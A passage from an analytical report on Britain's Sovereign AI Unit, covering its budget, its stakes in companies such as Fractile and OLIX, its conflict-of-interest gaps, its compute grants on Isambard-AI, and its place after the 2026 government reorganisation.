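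The unit would therefore need unusual powers. Clifford wanted it to invest in companies and form joint ventures with them, give them responsible access to valuable public data, and connect them with the national security agencies. Elsewhere in the plan, he proposed programme directors who could steer the AIRR's capacity towards national priorities. This was a significant change for model-building because a public supercomputer usually divides its time among many small projects, and nobody can train a large model on a small share.

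He asked for a "stake in frontier AI" rather than a national model. That could mean a share in a British laboratory, a specialist company whose products the big laboratories need, or perhaps just a good agreement with a foreign developer. The flexibility is sensible, since nobody in 2025 could say which part of the industry would be most profitable. It also makes the unit hard to judge, because almost any deal with an AI company could count as progress. A shareholding does not by itself keep a company British. Google had bought DeepMind and BioNTech had bought InstaDeep, and a minority investor in either would have made money from the sale without being able to stop it.

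### The unit's first year

The government accepted the recommendation. Within weeks, in February 2025, ministers credited the new Sovereign AI Unit with its first deal, an agreement between Britain and Anthropic on using AI in public services and the wider economy. The same announcement gave the AI Security Institute its present name. An agreement with an American developer was an odd start for a sovereign unit, although Clifford's wording allowed it.

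June's spending review provided up to £500 million for the unit, five times the Taskforce's original budget. For the first time, the money was for capability alone. It was only half of what DeepMind spent in 2023, so the unit could not have paid for a frontier laboratory even by spending everything in one year.

The unit's first project funded data for drug discovery rather than a language model. It put £8 million into OpenBind, a consortium that uses the Diamond Light Source, a research facility in Oxfordshire, to measure how drug molecules attach to proteins. Developers can then train drug-discovery models on the results. The unit also supported Encode, a fellowship that places AI specialists in scientific laboratories. OpenBind is close to what Tarassenko had recommended, because Britain is producing data that larger rivals lack rather than trying to outspend them on training. But companies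 in other countries can also use open scientific data, and American ones have the most computing power to exploit it.

By September the government was describing the unit in broader and less ambitious terms than Clifford had. Vallance said in the House of Lords exchange *Open Artificial Intelligence Service* (2025) that it would "advance UK strategic interests through supporting promising companies", as part of building capabilities in hardware, software and data. He did not mention the frontier, and a promising company need not be near it, so ministers had set themselves an easier target, and arguably a more realistic one for £500 million.

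Joint ventures had also become less definite. The Labour peer Lord Brooke asked whether the government would set up a sovereign AI service as a public-private partnership, with shares open to British citizens. Vallance answered that it would explore "novel commercial structures", including such partnerships, but did not commit the unit to any. In June 2026, in the House of Lords exchange *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government described the same money as "£500 million directly in UK AI firms", which fits neither OpenBind nor the fellowships.

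## What the Sovereign AI Unit funds and how it compares with the 2023 aim

The Sovereign AI Unit began investing in companies on 16 April 2026, 15 months after Matt Clifford proposed it. In the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, ministers compared it to a venture capital fund, which buys shares in young companies and relies on a few large successes to cover its losses on the rest. In April 2023, ministers had planned to spend on infrastructure and public services, whereas through the unit the state would own part of the companies it funds.

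### How the unit works

Sovereign AI, as the unit calls itself, takes small stakes, advertising investments of £1 million to £10 million. *From investment to sovereignty* (Sovereign AI, 2026) says the unit invests alongside private funds on market terms and has delegated authority so that it can decide as fast as they do. Boardwave (2026), a network for software founders, gave a ceiling of £20 million, but the unit's own figure is probably more reliable.

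A company can also get up to one million free GPU hours on the AI Research Resource (AIRR). Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists four tests for applicants: relevance to British capability, a route to growth, technical quality and a real need for the compute. Some of the first recipients also agreed to give the unit a right of first refusal, which lets it take up a future investment before others can. This condition is sensible because a company that trained a valuable model on a public machine would otherwise owe the public nothing.

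The grants cost the state less than they might seem to. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* puts the price of the supercomputer at £225 million. In *UK Sovereign AI*, Hazell (2026), who works at the centre that runs it, counts 5,400 chips, slightly fewer than the number Vallance gave peers in 2024. If they all ran day and night for five years, each GPU hour would cost about 95p. At that rate, the largest grant costs the state roughly £1 million, excluding electricity and staff.

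Companies the unit invests in get visa decisions within one working day and ten free visas for research staff. A later scheme refunds visa costs for some firms that have compute or a government contract but no investment from the unit.

### Conflicts of interest

James Wise chairs the unit and has remained a partner at the venture capital firm Balderton, TechRound reported. Balderton also invests in technology companies, so it could compete with the unit for a deal, or gain when the unit invests in a company Balderton already partly owns.

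There appears to be no published account of how Wise handles conflicts of interest. The unit has published one for Suzanne Ashman, its managing partner, who sets the investment strategy and oversees the deals. Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) explains that she was chosen from more than 60 candidates in a five-stage competition in which ministers played no part. She stays out of decisions that involve her own interests, under terms agreed with the Permanent Secretary, but the declaration does not list those interests. DSIT eventually named the AI companies in which Ian Hogarth, the 2023 Taskforce's chair, had held shares, so outsiders can check more about his interests than about Wise's or Ashman's, even though Wise and Ashman run a fund that buys shares.

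### The investments so far

By August the unit had taken stakes in five companies and supported 11 in all, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026). Three more investments in November brought the stakes to at least eight. These are the seven best documented:

| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it makes | Whole funding round | Company's valuation |
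|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Callosum | software that lets different chips work together | not given | not given |
| May | Ineffable Intelligence | new learning algorithms | not given | not given |
| May | Isomorphic Labs | medicines designed with AI | not given | not given |
| August | OLIX | chips for running AI models | nine figures | over $1 billion |
| November | Potential Sciences | AI for designing chemicals | eight figures | not given |
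| November | Fractile | chips for AI | over £500 million | over £5 billion |
| November | Agon | simulated battlefields for testing defence AI | $70 million | $450 million |

The unit's share of each round is missing because the unit does not comment on individual sums, according to EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI*. At the unit's usual cheque sizes, eight stakes would have cost between £8 million and £80 million.

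Investments of this size buy little influence at these companies' valuations. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) presents the Fractile deal as a way of "anchoring these critical capabilities on home soil". But £10 million is 0.2 per cent of a company worth £5 billion, too little to block a foreign takeover without special rights. The same sum would buy about 3 per cent of Agon, in which the National Security Strategic Investment Fund also invested, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026).

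The unit's test of what counts as British is also looser than the AI Council's, which included ownership. A company needs its founders, leadership, headquarters or a large share of its staff in Britain, and one of these seems to be enough. Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026) named Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of Google DeepMind, among the first companies to get investment. The looser test gives the unit better companies to choose from but weakens control over them.

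The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026) describes the unit's support for Potential Sciences, which received both an investment and time on the AIRR. The company suits the unit's methods well because it generates training data for chemistry from the laws of physics, which requires more computing but fewer slow laboratory experiments.

The six firms that received only compute in April were Prima Mente, Cosine, Cursive, Doubleword, Twig Bio and Odyssey. Their work ranges from brain disease to software agents. Ministers did not say how many hours of compute each would get.

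### The public-services competition

On 31 August the government opened a £100 million procurement scheme, described in HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026). The first four competitions are for raising productivity in the NHS, making public supercomputers more efficient, connecting AI to defence systems, and helping organisations manage the risks of AI agents. Companies can receive some payments upfront, because small firms often lose public contracts for lack of cash or a track record.

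This is the closest the unit has come to the April 2023 plan, which had the same budget. The new version is better designed in one respect, because each competition has a public body attached, such as the Ministry of Defence or the National Cyber Security Centre, so an organisation that has the problem is involved from the start. This meets Neil Lawrence's objection to the 2023 Taskforce. The companies keep the intellectual property, which helps them sell elsewhere, but a department may later have to pay for a product whose development it funded.

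### How much money is committed

Official figures for the fund's budget differ. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £60 million for the fund, half of what the AI Security Institute got in the same package. A month later, the Cabinet Office put the increase at £140 million. By December, the unit was advertising a fund of more than £600 million, which is consistent with the Cabinet Office's figure (£640 million in total) but not the Treasury's (£560 million).

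The traceable commitments are £8 million for the OpenBind drug-discovery data, £8 million to £80 million in shares, and up to £100 million for procurement. They come to between £116 million and £188 million, or 18 to 29 per cent of the £640 million. Most of this is a maximum for contracts, so the amount paid out is smaller. The total excludes the free compute, the fellowships and the grants for datasets and automated laboratories. In April ministers spoke of a £282 million offer for research and development but did not make clear whether it came out of the £500 million. If it did, only £218 million of the original budget remained for everything else, enough for about 21 of the largest cheques.

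### The £400 million and the £1.1 billion

At London Tech Week on 8 June 2026, Keir Starmer announced £400 million for specialist AI chips, and his technology secretary, Liz Kendall, launched a £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan, which includes the £400 million. According to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*, the chip money will equip a £750 million supercomputer due in 2030, which accounts for most of the plan.

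The unit's £500 million is separate. DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) includes the fund among its measures, but the other items already reach £1.118 billion without it:

- £750 million for the supercomputer
- up to £150 million from the state-owned British Business Bank for a venture fund run by the American firm Playground Global
- £120 million for developing and testing new hardware
- £80 million for skills
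- £18 million for hardware security

SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* discusses a "£1.1 billion AI sovereignty plan" that appears to be the same plan under another name, since it has the same total and includes the same £750 million supercomputer. Edinburgh's new supercomputer, which also costs £750 million, is in neither budget.

The hardware plan still matters to the unit's companies because £150 million of the chip money is an advance market commitment, in which the government promises to buy hardware that meets an agreed specification before anyone sells it commercially. On 6 December it awarded contracts worth £146.8 million to Fractile, OLIX and a third British company, Lumai, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). The average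 is £49 million each, nearly five times the unit's largest advertised cheque. For Fractile and OLIX, the state is much more important as a customer than as a shareholder, which is roughly what the AI Council had recommended. But the lack of conflict-of-interest rules is more of a problem when the state owns shares in two companies to which it has awarded large contracts.

### Lumen Sovereign and UK-LLM

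None of the seven companies in the table is building a British ChatGPT. Ineffable Intelligence perhaps comes closest to the "stake in frontier AI" that Clifford wanted. Several firms with compute grants are training foundation models, but Prima Mente's and Twig Bio's are models of biology, and Odyssey's learns how the physical world behaves.

The best candidate is Lumen Sovereign, from the London start-up Cosine. City AM's *Britain's first sovereign AI model secures blue-chip backing* called it a "UK-built frontier model" and said it would be trained entirely on Isambard-AI, using computing hours awarded through the unit. BT, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and BAE Systems are among the companies that have agreed to help set its security requirements and commercial uses. They are advisers and likely customers, but City AM did not report that any of them was paying for the training. Cosine was training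 the model in June and planned to deliver it in late 2026. Neither City AM nor Hazell gives its size.

Hazell describes Lumen Sovereign more narrowly, as a coding model. City AM expected customers to use it for legal review, money-laundering investigations and healthcare administration as well, so it may turn out to be fairly general. Its main attraction is that banks and defence contractors can run it on their own systems, where no foreign government can switch it off. That concern was topical because the American export order against Anthropic's models came in the same week as the announcement. The unit provides compute for Lumen Sovereign and has not announced a shareholding in Cosine.

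UK-LLM is an older and more modest project, which University College London started in 2023 as BritLLM. Working with Bangor University and the chipmaker Nvidia, the team further trains Nvidia's open models on Isambard-AI so that they can reason in Welsh as well as English. Nvidia presented the work in September 2025. The base models are far smaller than frontier systems. UK-LLM is not among the unit's announced recipients, although it uses the same public supercomputer. No project built so far has a name closer to BritGPT, but UK-LLM's underlying model is American.

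### What one million GPU hours can train

With all 5,400 chips running, Isambard-AI supplies 129,600 GPU hours a day, so one million GPU hours would take up the whole machine for about 7.7 days.

OpenAI reported using 2.1 million GPU hours to train gpt-oss-120b, which it released for public download in August 2025. On chips of the same generation, that is about 16 days of Isambard-AI, or slightly more than two of the unit's largest grants. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported 2.8 million GPU hours for its V3 model, released in December 2024, excluding experiments before the final run. Training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model would have taken 31 grants of the same size. All three models are well behind the most capable models of late 2026.

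A company with a single grant could train a smaller model from scratch or adapt a large open one. If Cosine received no more than the advertised maximum, adapting an open model seems more likely for a system meant to compete with the best coding models. The result could still be very useful to a bank. But Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting, quoted by SC Media UK, says a business that runs models on its own infrastructure has "operational sovereignty" while remaining strategically dependent if the most capable models belong to companies abroad. An adapted open model keeps working if its original developer withdraws, but Britain would still depend on someone else to publish the next one.

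The calculation also shows that Isambard-AI itself is less of an obstacle than the way the unit shares it out. The machine could train a model the size of gpt-oss-120b in just over two weeks if nobody else used it. The limit of one million GPU hours per company works against the concentration of capacity that Clifford wanted, but demand makes it hard to concentrate capacity. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications in three months for over 67 million GPU hours, while Isambard-AI provides about 47 million in a year. In June the government doubled the compute available to the unit's companies as a group, yet in December the unit was still advertising the same maximum for each company.

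### Whether the fund is too small

For a general-purpose frontier model, it is. Fractile alone raised as much in one round as the unit's entire original budget.

The unit says it will succeed by concentrating on areas where Britain already has strengths and government support could make the difference, "not by outspending larger economies". It calls this a "sovereign edge", rather than a "sovereign wall" around the whole industry. According to Hazell, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan made a similar argument at London Tech Week, saying that sovereignty means having enough leverage to make one's own choices. The reasoning is that if foreign developers need British chips, they will be slower to cut Britain off.

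This is a reasonable answer for chips, where a few million pounds can help a young company make its first product, which the state can then buy. It is less convincing as a description of the unit's work as a whole. In May the unit named five areas of focus, and by December it had six: computing hardware, foundation models, health, scientific discovery, safety, and robotics and industry. These cover most of what an AI company might do, so the funding is hardly concentrated. Split evenly, £640 million would give each area about £107 million, close to the Taskforce's whole budget in 2023.

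The leverage argument also depends on companies staying under British influence, which the unit's small stakes do little to secure. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* reports that Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons technology committee, called on 7 July for "a realistic plan to achieve sovereign capabilities in critical areas". The committee complained that the government had not clearly identified which technologies and partners mattered most, but it did not want Britain to build every layer of AI for itself.

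### The reorganisation of July 2026

Later that month the government broke up DSIT. AI strategy and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, while the business department took on science and was renamed. Ministers also created an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance and, as in 2023, cited the Vaccine Taskforce as their model. Vallance had helped set up the Vaccine Taskforce when he was the government's chief scientific adviser.

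The official fact sheet on the changes does not mention the Sovereign AI Unit. On 28 July the OECD's *UK Sovereign AI Unit* (2026) still listed it as part of DSIT. Six days later the Cabinet Office announced the OLIX investment, and it later announced all three of the November deals. The unit is therefore very probably part of the Cabinet Office, with Narayan as its minister, though no published document seems to confirm this. Vallance, as chair of the AI Taskforce, welcomed the Potential Sciences investment, but this is weak evidence that he has any authority over the unit.

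Ashman agreed her conflict-of-interest terms in May, when the unit still belonged to DSIT. Someone in another department must now enforce them, but the government has not said who.
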